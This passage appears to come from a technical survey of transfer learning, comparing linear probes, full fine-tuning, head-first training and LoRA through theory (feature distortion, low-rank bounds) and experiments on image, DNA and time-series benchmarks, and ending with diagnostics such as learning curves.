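All five predictors fit the training data exactly. With the head at −1, fine-tuning reverses the sign of b₁ more easily than the sign of w, so the network gets the sign of x₂ wrong.

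The general theorem is a lower bound that holds at every moment of fine-tuning, so stopping early doesn't avoid it. The root of the mean squared error on the later inputs is at least

√v·[(cos α/√k)·min(A, A²/‖w*‖)/(1 + ‖w*‖)² − ε].

Here v is the smallest variance of the later inputs in any direction, and ε is the distance of the pretrained features from perfect ones. The angle α is the largest angle between the feature directions and the space perpendicular to the training inputs. A measures how wrong the initial head is, with A² = |(w₀·w*)² − (w*·w*)²|. In the example where the head starts at 0, with an irrelevant third input added to meet the theorem's conditions, the bound on the squared error is 0.06 and the actual value is 0.14. Because the formula for A squares w₀·w*, both A and the bound are zero for a head that starts at −w*, even though fine-tuning then learns x₁ − x₂.

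When the features are perfect, the probe has no error on any input. When they are slightly wrong, Kumar and colleagues prove that fine-tuning does better on inputs like the training data, because it can remove an error floor that the probe cannot. But on inputs unlike the training data, the ratio of the probe's error to fine-tuning's error goes to zero as the features approach perfection.

Kumar and colleagues tested ten shifts between training and test images, such as from sketches to photographs and paintings, or from North American satellite images to African and European ones. On average, fine-tuning was about 2 points more accurate than a linear probe on images like the training data (85.1% against 82.9%) and 7 points less accurate on the shifted images (59.3% against 66.2%). Most of the 7 points come from three shifts, where fine-tuning trailed by 18 to 24 points. On the other seven,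 it trailed by an average of about one point. Fine-tuning did better on the two test sets built to resemble the training data closely.

The result also depends on good pretrained features. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the pretraining method MoCo-v2 with its weaker predecessor MoCo-v1, fine-tuning could beat the probe on shifted images too.

Choosing the stopping point by accuracy on the shifted images helped fine-tuning only a little. It reached 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for a probe tuned the same way, which agrees with the theorem. The direct test of distortion is weaker evidence. On one dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The features of familiar images moved more, as the explanation predicts, but those of shifted images moved almost as far, whereas in the linear model the features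 of inputs outside the training directions do not change.

### Training the head first

Since the damage starts with a bad head, Kumar and colleagues propose training a linear probe first, then fine-tuning the whole network starting from that probe. The errors r_i are then small when φ starts to change. In the two-input example, the probe makes them zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing. The proof covers only perfect features, for which the probe alone would be enough. In the experiments, head-first training averaged 85.7% accuracy on familiar images and 68.9% on shifted ones, better than linear probing or fine-tuning alone.

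A later account applies to networks that are not linear. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, replace the network with its first-order approximation around the weights at the start of fine-tuning. The change in the output then has two parts. One comes from retraining the head on the pretrained features and would occur in a probe as well. The other comes from changes in φ and has the form

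V₀·K(x, x_i)·V₀ᵀ·δ_i,

where V₀ is the starting head, δ_i is the error on training example i, and K measures how much a change in the weights of φ that affects x_i also affects x. The change in the features themselves is K(x, x_i)·V₀ᵀδ_i, so V₀ enters once there and twice in the output. With a head twice as long, the features need to move only half as far for the same change in output.

Head-first training therefore protects the features by making δ_i smaller, as Kumar and colleagues argued, and by making V₀ much longer, because the usual classification loss keeps falling as predictions become more confident. Tomihari and Sato measured both the head's length and the change in features in a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The probe increased the length of the head from 0.78 to 31. Fine-tuning then moved the features by 4.7 on average, compared with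 21.6 without a probe.

Long head-first training also made the predictions overconfident. The largest gap between predicted and actual probabilities was 64% with head-first training and 53% without it. Dividing the outputs by a constant chosen on validation data reduced these gaps to 14% and 26%, respectively. The analysis assumes a single epoch of training and small weight changes, so it may not fully describe longer runs.

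Protecting the features is a mistake if they need to change. *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2023) shows that the average movement of the features is at most a constant times the average error at the start of fine-tuning. If the head already fits the training data perfectly, there is no error to change the features, so the defects of φ remain. When a network pretrained on ImageNet was fine-tuned on a small set of object photographs, final accuracy was highest if the head's training had been stopped before it converged. Ren and colleagues also suggest resetting some later layers of the network and training them as part of the head.

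Head-first training can push the features in the wrong direction when a feature is missing. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) consider Gaussian inputs and a target that is a sum of m + 1 ReLU neurons with perpendicular unit weight vectors. Pretraining has found m of the neurons exactly. The missing neuron's output is independent of the others, so no head on the frozen features can have an error below that output's variance, which is 0.34. Training the head raises the weights on the known neurons to make up for the missing neuron's average output. With m = 10, the best weights are about 1.08, compared with the correct value of 1. Boursier and Flammarion report that fine-tuning from such a head does not reach zero test error in their setting.

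Their alternative continually refits the head optimally while the neurons change slowly, like the fast-learning heads in the two-input example. A neuron's direction changes at a rate inversely proportional to the squared length of its weight vector. The unused neuron starts with a very short weight vector, so it turns towards the missing feature before the pretrained neurons have moved noticeably. They prove that a number of samples proportional to d is enough to recover the new feature, regardless of m, but is not enough from a random start. The result relies on exact pretrained features, noiseless labels and the idealised training speeds.

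### Limiting how far φ may move

Engineers can choose options between a frozen φ and unrestricted fine-tuning by limiting how far φ may move and in which directions. AdaptRep, discussed in the previous section, instead prepares a starting φ that needs to move only a little.

*Proxy-FDA* (2025) describes methods that penalize distance from the pretrained model, in weights or in features, and others that average the original and fine-tuned models. In the one-layer linear case, a penalty on ‖θ − θ_S‖² amounts to ridge regression for the difference θ_T − θ_S. For ρ = 0.9 and 900 samples in the table above, the best penalty reduces the excess risk of fine-tuning from 0.38 to about 0.08, compared with 0.23 for the best ridge regression from scratch. Much of the excess risk from estimating a thousand weights therefore comes from fitting the data exactly. The engineer has to choose the penalty with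 held-out data because ‖θ_T − θ_S‖ is unknown.

**Small learning rates.** Lowering all learning rates together does not prevent distortion if training still runs to convergence, since Kumar and colleagues find distortion even with infinitely small steps. A small rate helps if training stops while the weights are still close to their initial values, or if the feature extractor φ learns more slowly than the head.

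**Unfreezing some layers.** Training only the later layers keeps the early weights fixed but doesn't limit how far the later weights can move, so training can still distort the later layers.

**Low-rank changes.** A LoRA correction of rank r to a d × d weight matrix has about 2rd trainable parameters instead of d². This limits the number of directions in which the matrix can change, but not the size of the change. Tomihari and Sato prove that, in a linear model and to first order, LoRA's effect through the features is close to that of full fine-tuning, up to a scale factor. In their language model, LoRA with a new head moved the features by 10.6, half as far as full fine-tuning but more than twice as far as head-first fine-tuning.

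### When a low-rank change is enough

*Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* gives formal conditions for a network g(Wx) with a frozen matrix W₀ and a Lipschitz function g, meaning that its output changes at most in proportion to its input. Let Δ* be the best possible change to W₀. The theorem makes four assumptions:

1. The loss is bounded and changes at most in proportion to the prediction.
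2. The inputs have bounded length.
3. Δ* has rank at most r and a limited size, and no change of any rank does better.
4. Near Δ*, the excess risk lies between two constant multiples of the squared distance from Δ*.

The best fit of rank r then has an excess risk of at most a constant times rd·log(n_T)/n_T, plus a small term for unlucky samples. When Δ* has rank exactly r, no method confined to changes of rank r can improve on the rate rd/n_T by more than a logarithmic factor. With d = 512, r = 8 and 10,000 samples, rd/n_T is 0.41, while the ratio for a full matrix, d²/n_T, is 26. As with the earlier transfer bounds, the published constant is very large and includes a factor of 2¹⁵.

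The result depends mostly on Assumption 3. If Δ* has rank higher than r, the error has a new floor proportional to the sum of σᵢ² over all i > r, where σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the singular values of Δ* and give the size of the change in each successive direction. A low-rank correction therefore has its own representation error, which is smaller than that of a frozen φ but can still be large.

Suppose σᵢ = 1/i, the noise variance is one, and the model is linear in a 1000 × 1000 weight matrix with uncorrelated inputs of unit variance. The floor is then about 1/r, and counting weights gives an estimation error of roughly 2rd/n_T. With 100,000 samples, their sum is smallest at about r = 7, where each is close to 0.14. Quadrupling the number of samples doubles the best rank. Estimating the whole matrix by least squares would take more than a million samples to reach the same total error.

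Khazem (2026), in *AdapterTune*, derives a similar bound for adapters, small trainable modules inserted between frozen layers. If L layers have adapters of rank r, the excess risk is of order √(Σσᵢ²) + √(Ldr/n_T), where the σᵢ now describe the shift in the features that the task needs and the sum again runs over i > r. Khazem treats the shift as linear, ignores interactions between layers and only sketches the proof. The bound predicts diminishing returns from increasing the rank, which agrees with one of Khazem's image experiments, where accuracy rose by 0.27 points from rank 8 to 32 and by 0.10 points from rank 32 to 64.

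For nonlinear networks, Zeng and Lee's *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2023) studies a frozen network at least as deep as the target network. According to *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* (2026), it proves under mild assumptions that low-rank changes can turn the frozen network into the target exactly if the rank exceeds an explicit threshold. Below that threshold, its error bound does not depend on the rank, so the bound cannot show whether rank 8 is much better than rank 4. The theorem also establishes only that suitable changes exist, not how many target samples are needed to find them.

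## Frozen or adapted: what experiments show and how to tell which limit binds

Engineers can rarely compute the error floor of a trained network's frozen features, and the bounds on estimation error are usually too loose to help. They can instead freeze part of the network, retrain the rest and measure the result, as researchers have done systematically since at least 2014.

### Freezing a network layer by layer

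In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) split the 1000 classes of ImageNet at random into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each. They trained one eight-layer network on each half. Then they copied the first n layers of the A network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on B. If this new network performs as well as the one trained on B from the start, the first n layers are general enough for B.

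Accuracy could fall because the frozen features don't suit the task or because the network was cut in two. To separate these causes, the experiment includes a control that freezes the lower layers of the B network and retrains the upper layers on B. These features already suit the task, so any loss in the control must come from the cut.

With one or two frozen layers, neither network lost accuracy. The control did worse when the cut came after layer 3, 4, 5 or 6, especially 4 and 5, and had almost recovered by layer 7. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that neighbouring layers in the middle of the network had adapted to each other during joint training, and that the upper layers could not relearn this fit alone. In the networks transferred from A, this effect caused most of the loss at layers 3 to 5, while at layers 6 and 7 most of it came from features too specific to A.

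The control loses accuracy because training failed to find a head as good as the original upper layers. Those layers are one possible head on the frozen layers, and they reach the full accuracy, so the loss is not representation error. The transfer bound of Tripuraneni and colleagues assumes that the engineer finds the head with the lowest training error. This assumption is safe for a linear probe, where the training problem is convex, but not for a head of four or five layers.

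Freezing also reduced accuracy more when the tasks were less similar. When A held man-made objects and B natural ones, freezing up to the last transferable layer lowered accuracy by about 25 points, compared with 8 for the random halves. Frozen random filters did much worse than transferred features in either split, and their accuracy was near chance from the third layer on. But the training loss did not converge with three random layers, so poor optimisation may explain part of that result.

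Fine-tuning the copied layers removed the loss, and the transferred networks ended up 1.6 points more accurate on average than networks trained only on B. Longer training does not explain this, because the fine-tuned control trained just as long without the same gain. In the linear models of the previous section, the starting point stops mattering once there are more samples than weights. This network has tens of millions of weights and only 645,000 images, so its starting point could still matter, though no theorem predicts by how much.

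These results come from one 2012-style architecture and a large target dataset. The size of the effects, and the layers where they appear, may differ in current networks.

### Fine-tuning with ten images per class

Freezing leaves fewer weights to train, which suggests that it should work better when target data are scarce. Luo, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (March 2026), using ten image datasets that included textures, satellite images, fungi and diseased leaves. They drew 600 small tasks from each dataset, usually with 2 to 15 classes and never with more than ten training images per class. The pretrained network was CLIP's image encoder.

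| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 77.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.0 |
| LoRA | 81.2 |
| Best method tested (small task-specific adapters) | 82.3 |

Full fine-tuning beat the probe on all ten datasets. The gap was largest on diseased leaves (8.4 points), hand drawings (8.1) and satellite images (6.1), and smallest on flowers (0.4), where the probe already reached 95.5%. This pattern is consistent with the probe having a higher error floor on images unlike ordinary photographs, although the gap on fungi was only 2.1 points.

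Luo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning tens of millions of weights on so few images avoids severe overfitting because the weights stay close to their pretrained values, which acts as a form of regularization. They found that full fine-tuning changed each block of the network by only 0.01 to 0.07 in total length, compared with 0.4 to 1.0 for LoRA. This is consistent with the linear theory, in which the excess risk with n_T < d depends on the distance between the source and target weights and can be small for any d. Even the probe fits several hundred weights per class to ten images or fewer, so the simple estimate σ²k/n_T does not describe it well.

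In Luo and colleagues' paired comparison over 6,000 tasks, LoRA was ahead of full fine-tuning by 0.85 points, though the difference was not statistically significant on six of the ten datasets. These figures do not support their claim that full fine-tuning consistently outperforms the low-rank methods. LoRA also took 5.5 hours, compared with 13.3 for full fine-tuning.

The choice of pretrained network affected accuracy more than the choice of method. When every network was fully fine-tuned, accuracy ranged from 68.9% for ResNet-50, an older network, to 85.3% for DINOv2-base, which was pretrained on 142 million images. On CLIP, accuracy varied by about five points across methods.

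### A floor that depends on the task

The same frozen network can be nearly sufficient for one task and useless for another. Datta, Shatabda and Rahman showed this in *Frozen but Not Always Accessible* (August 2026) with DNABERT-2, a DNA language model with 117 million weights. They compared the frozen encoder with the same encoder after LoRA fine-tuning, using the same data splits, preprocessing and type of head (a small nonlinear network) for both. Scores are out of 100.

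| Task | Frozen | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Promoters, where cells start reading a gene | 94.8 | 97.2 |
| Promoters of one common type (TATA) | 93.4 | 96.0 |
| Splice sites, where cells cut and rejoin RNA | 49.6 | 95.3 |
| Enhancers, which regulate distant genes | 59.5 | 54.1 |
| Sites bound by the protein histone H3 | 71.0 | 79.0 |

Freezing lowered the score on promoters by less than three points and cut the computing time by a factor of seven to ten. On splice sites, it lowered the score by almost 46 points.

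A likely reason is that the head receives only the average of the features the encoder computes for each short piece of the sequence. Averaging retains much of a promoter's signal, because a promoter affects the composition of a whole stretch of DNA, but it dilutes the signal of a splice site, which depends on a few letters at an exact position. The LoRA network also averages its features before the head, so fine-tuning must have changed the earlier layers to make the local signal strong enough to survive averaging.

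Datta and colleagues tried other ways of combining the pieces. For another model, HyenaDNA, weighting the pieces by the size of their features gave 0.5243 on splice sites, against 0.5240 for a plain average. They note that a head with access to every position might still recover more. The 46 points therefore measure the floor only for heads on averaged features, and a different head could lower that floor without changing φ.

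They also report that middle layers expose splice information better than the last layer, but the evidence is thin. In a third model, the best layer had an accuracy of 0.64 and the last about 0.60, but their F1 scores, which balance missed sites against false alarms, were almost equal (0.527 and about 0.52).

The frozen network outperformed the LoRA-adapted one on enhancers. Estimation error could explain this, but Datta and colleagues describe their LoRA run as a conservative reference rather than a fully tuned one, so a better training setup might reverse the result.

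### Large heads on a frozen image encoder

The strongest case for freezing comes from *DINOv3* (2025), which describes an image encoder with seven billion weights, pretrained without labels. With the encoder frozen, a detector with 100 million trainable weights scored 66.1 on COCO, a standard object-detection test. The best fine-tuned competitor, with about two billion trainable weights, scored 66.0. On a version of the test with altered image styles, the frozen system led 66.4 to 64.0. The frozen encoder also matched the best fine-tuned system, at 63.0, on ADE20k, which tests labelling every pixel of a scene.

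The heads in these systems are much more complex than linear probes. The pixel-labelling head has 927 million weights and was trained on about 260,000 labelled images from three datasets. A linear head on the same encoder scored 55.9, seven points lower. Some of that difference probably comes from information that a linear layer cannot use, but the large head also had more training data and sharper images.

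In terms of the bounds, DINOv3 shows a low floor for a rich class of heads when n_T is large. It provides little evidence about transfer from 50 or 500 samples. It also compares different networks, so a fine-tuned DINOv3 might have scored higher still. Apart from accuracy, freezing is practical because a single pass through the encoder can serve many tasks.

### Retraining the last layer to remove a shortcut

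A network can score well on its training population by relying on a spurious feature, one that merely accompanies the label. For example, if most scans of sick patients come from one type of scanner, the scanner type predicts the disease, but it fails for sick patients scanned on another type.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) argues for Deep Feature Reweighting, a method that reduces a network's reliance on spurious correlations by retraining only the last layer on a small dataset in which the groups are equally common. The method assumes that ordinary training has learned the genuine features too, and that the only problem is that the head gives them too little weight.

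A small example shows how much retraining the head can change accuracy. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let φ provide two features. The first is a real sign of the disease, z₁ = y + noise with variance one. The second is the scanner type z₂, which equals y in 95% of the source cases. The linear head with the lowest log loss has weight 2 on z₁ and ln 19 ≈ 2.94 on z₂. It is right in 96% of source cases, but in only 32% of those where z₂ differs from y. If the engineer retrains the head on data where the scanner type is unrelated to the disease, the weight on z₂ drops to zero and accuracy is 84% whether or not z₂ matches y.

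The representation did not change, so the 32% came entirely from the head. A small dataset is enough because the new head has only two weights to learn. However, the new head lowers accuracy on the original population from 96% to 84%.

If φ could hold only one feature, source training would favour the scanner type, which alone gives 95% accuracy, over the genuine sign, which gives 84%. No head could then beat chance on the balanced data. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tests last-layer retraining on medical data. Retraining improved accuracy on the worst group, but the network remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

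### Reading a learning curve

To find which limit applies to a task, an engineer can train the frozen network's head on increasing amounts of target data and plot test error against n_T. If the curve is still falling, estimation error remains. If it flattens well above the error of an adapted model, the gap is probably representation error.

The Gaussian example used earlier to compare five frozen features with a hundred raw inputs shows how far this can go. If b is again the share of the signal that the features miss, adding the noise σ² to the frozen head's excess risk gives its total test error,

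(σ² + b)·(n_T − 1)/(n_T − k − 1).

The limited sample accounts for a fraction k/(n_T − 1) of this total, whatever σ² and b are. With 5 features and 50 samples, that fraction is about 10%, so ten times as much data could hardly reduce the total. With 768 features and 1,000 samples, it is 77%.

One measurement of the test error is therefore enough to estimate the plateau. With k = 5, σ² = 1 and b = 0.3, the expected test error at 50 samples is 1.448, and multiplying it by 44/49 gives a plateau of 1.30. As n_T grows, the training error rises toward the same level, averaging 1.17 with 50 samples and 1.29 with 1,000.

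The frozen features alone are not enough to separate noise from representation error in this plateau, but comparing the frozen head with an adapted model gives a lower bound on the representation error. Ridge regression on all hundred inputs has a total error of about 1.30 at 300 samples and 1.10 at 1,000. Noise is part of that total, so it can be at most about 1.10, and at least about 0.2 of the frozen head's 1.30 is representation error.

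These formulas hold for least squares on Gaussian features. For other heads and losses, the engineer has to measure the curves at several sample sizes and judge their shape.

Goswami and Ganguly (May 2026) published such curves in *Learning Transferable Predictability Representations*. Their network reads a short stretch of a time series and scores how predictable the underlying process is, on five levels from steady motion to pure noise. They pretrained it on twelve simulated chaotic systems and adapted it to five new ones. The table gives the average slope of the score across the five levels; the ideal slope is 2.

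| Labelled stretches | Trained from scratch | Head only | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.54 | 1.12 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| 25 | 0.96 | 1.15 | 1.39 |
| 50 | 1.06 | 1.18 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 1.06 | 1.18 | 1.49 |

The head-only curve is nearly flat and stays below the curve for full adaptation, as expected from representation error. But the pretrained network already scored 1.12 on these systems without any adaptation, so retraining the head, which has about 66,000 weights and started from its pretrained values, changed the score very little. The features may lack what the new systems need, or the head may have barely moved. The head's training error would help distinguish these cases, as would training a head from scratch.

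Results also varied widely between the systems, with standard deviations of about 0.5 for the head-only and fully adapted networks. Two of the five, Thomas's system and the forced pendulum, contain sine terms that no source system had. On these two, even the fully adapted network could not reliably distinguish strong chaos from randomised copies of the same signal. Poor coverage by the source tasks would produce this failure.

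### What else can flatten a curve

Label noise raises the error curves of both the frozen and adapted models. If both curves flatten at the same level, the cause may be noise or another limit that the models share. Having a second person independently label a few hundred test examples gives a rough estimate of the noise.

**Weak optimisation.** A badly trained model can look like one with a high error floor. When Yosinski and colleagues trained their network from scratch on smaller versions of ImageNet, it reached 38% accuracy with 250 images per class but stayed at chance with 100, because training failed to converge. Few-shot fine-tuning is especially sensitive to learning rates. On one task with one image per class, Luo and colleagues saw accuracy range from about 20% to over 60% as they varied them. Across ten tasks from the same dataset, the best learning rate for the encoder varied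 by a factor of 25.

A bad learning rate for the adapted model would make the frozen one look better than it is. Tuning the rate on a large validation set unfairly favors the adapted model, because a real few-shot problem has no such set. Cross-validation on the few training images did worse than a single setting chosen for the whole dataset. Luo and colleagues instead average the outputs of models trained with a range of settings. On one dataset this gave 70.2% accuracy, close to the 71.0% of the best setting and well above the 60.0% average over the settings.

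A good test for a head of several layers is to retrain it on the source task and check whether it regains the original accuracy, as Yosinski and colleagues did in their control.

**Regularization.** A fixed penalty on the weights can cause a plateau by itself, as in the earlier example where a useful feature with tiny values stayed unused even with unlimited data. Putting all features on the same scale and retuning the penalty for each n_T reduces this risk.

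Results vary greatly from one small sample to another. For a task with one image per class, Luo and colleagues found that the 95% interval for accuracy ran from below 50% to above 80%. Each point on a few-shot learning curve should therefore be an average over many random samples, and the two models being compared should receive the same samples.

### Comparing probes

Once a linear probe's curve has flattened, a nonlinear probe on the same features can show whether another head could recover the missing performance. If the nonlinear probe does much better, the information is present but a linear layer cannot use it, as in the sea-ice example. If it does no better, the information may be absent, or the larger probe may need more samples. The comparison is therefore most informative at the largest n_T.

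A randomly initialised network of the same design is a useful baseline. *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* includes one in its probes for abnormal kidneys, where it reached an AUC of 0.544 at its best depth. An encoder pretrained with VoCo reached 0.556, so its pretraining added almost nothing that a linear head could use from the averaged features. The 0.605 reported earlier for another pretrained encoder is a clearer gain over the random network.

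The table lists common patterns with the term of the bounds that each one points to.

| Observation | Likely limit | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen curve still falls, and training error is far below test error | Estimation error, about σ²k/n_T | Collect target samples, use fewer features or penalize the weights |
| Frozen curve is flat, and a nonlinear probe does better | Floor for linear heads | Use a larger head |
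| Frozen curve is flat for every head, and an adapted model does better | Representation error D(φ̂) | Cut the network earlier or adapt φ |
| Both curves flatten at the same level | Noise σ², or a limit both models share | Check the labels, then try another pretrained network |
| Both models do well on familiar inputs, and both fail on new ones | Shift between training and test inputs | Collect samples from the new population |
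| Retrained head cannot regain its source accuracy | Optimisation, which the frozen-feature bounds leave out | Change the training procedure |

### Counting examples near the boundary

A learning curve requires the labels that the engineer hopes to save. In November 2026, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations*, proposed a measure that needs only a few. The engineer fits a linear probe and then counts how many other examples fall close to its decision boundary in feature space. For a strip that extends a distance ε to each side, the measure is

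(fraction of examples within the strip) / (ε × fraction in the smaller predicted class).

If 60 of 1,000 examples lie within 0.1 of the boundary and the probe assigns 400 of the 1,000 to the smaller class, the result is 0.06/(0.1 × 0.4) = 1.5. Calculating this requires only the labels used to fit the probe. A high value means many examples are ambiguous, so the learner probably needs more labels to place the boundary well.

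They prove that, to first order, a smooth, invertible map of the features changes the measure only through how much it stretches distances across the boundary. Stretching along the boundary spreads the examples more thinly but lengthens the boundary by the same factor, so these effects cancel. Doubling the distances across the boundary halves the measure.

A test on real features used eight pairs of CIFAR-100 classes and two frozen image encoders. Doubling the features in the direction across the class boundary reduced the number of labels needed to reach 90% of the best accuracy achieved with all the data from 3.6 to 2.1 per class. Stretching them along the boundary changed that number by only 0.02. A linear head can undo any such stretch, so the lowest error a linear head can reach stays the same. The reduction in labels therefore comes entirely from lower estimation error, as with the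 weakly scaled feature described earlier. An engineer could not use this method directly, because the direction came from a probe trained on all the labels.

The measure predicted the number of labels needed fairly well. It was computed from a probe trained on two examples per class and tested on 40 pairs of classes and four encoders. Its rank correlation with that number was 0.78 when further examples were chosen at random and 0.83 when they were the ones the probe was least sure about. But existing diagnostics already contain most of this information. Adding the new measure to them raised the share of variation explained from 73.4% to 74.9%. Using it to choose between the two most promising encoders lowered the average number of wasted labels from 0.058 to 0.030 per class, a small saving in absolute terms.

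The measure also cannot detect representation error. Suppose the only feature is always +3 or −3 and its sign matches the label 70% of the time. No example lies near the boundary, so the measure is zero, but every head is wrong at least 30% of the time. If the raw input fully determines the label, the representation causes all of that 30% error.

### Why a good probe does not guarantee a good fine-tuned model

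Engineers often use probes to choose which pretrained network to fine-tune. *EMG-FM-Bench* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) tested this practice on recordings of muscle activity, using nine pretrained models and 19 classification datasets. Fine-tuning beat the linear probe in 136 of the 171 combinations, and the average gain across all 171 was 13.3 points. The models that did best overall as frozen encoders also tended to do best overall after fine-tuning (rank correlation 0.88). But the best model under a probe was also the best after fine-tuning on only one of the 19 datasets.

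*Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) found a similar mismatch when it compared DINOv3 with ordinary ImageNet pretraining for finding surface defects. With frozen encoders, the two performed almost equally well. Fine-tuning clearly improved the DINOv3 network but not the other.

The linear theory explains why this can happen. A probe's floor depends on how much of the target lies outside the features, while the result of fine-tuning also depends on how far the weights have to move. An example is the one-layer model of the previous section, with source and target weights of length one, no noise and half as many samples as inputs. If the inner product ρ between the source and target weights is 0.9, the probe's floor is 0.19 and fine-tuning's excess risk is 0.1. If ρ is −0.9, the probe's floor is the same, because its single weight can change sign, but fine-tuning's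 excess risk is 1.9. Training from scratch would give an excess risk of 0.5 in both cases.

Fine-tuning can also make a good frozen model worse. In the muscle benchmark, MOMENT-B averaged 52.2% with a probe, 46.8% after fine-tuning and 57.3% when trained from scratch. Its pretrained weights were thus a poor starting point under the settings Wu and colleagues used for every model, though other settings might have changed the order. *Now We Know?* links a similar loss in satellite models to the size of the image patches the encoder takes as input. Fine-tuning clearly helped with small patches, but with large ones it could make the features worse than the frozen ones.

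When Wu and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models on people who were not in the training data, accuracy fell by 11.1 points on average. Five labelled examples per class from the new group recovered less than half of the loss in macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over classes. Kumar and colleagues' theory of feature distortion predicts that frozen encoders with good features should lose less accuracy than fine-tuned ones on new inputs. Wu and colleagues' benchmark can't test this because it reports probes only for people in the training data. DINOv3's lead on altered images is consistent with the prediction, but its competitors used different encoders. A direct test would compare frozen and fine-tuned versions of one pretrained network, using the same people for training and new people for testing.
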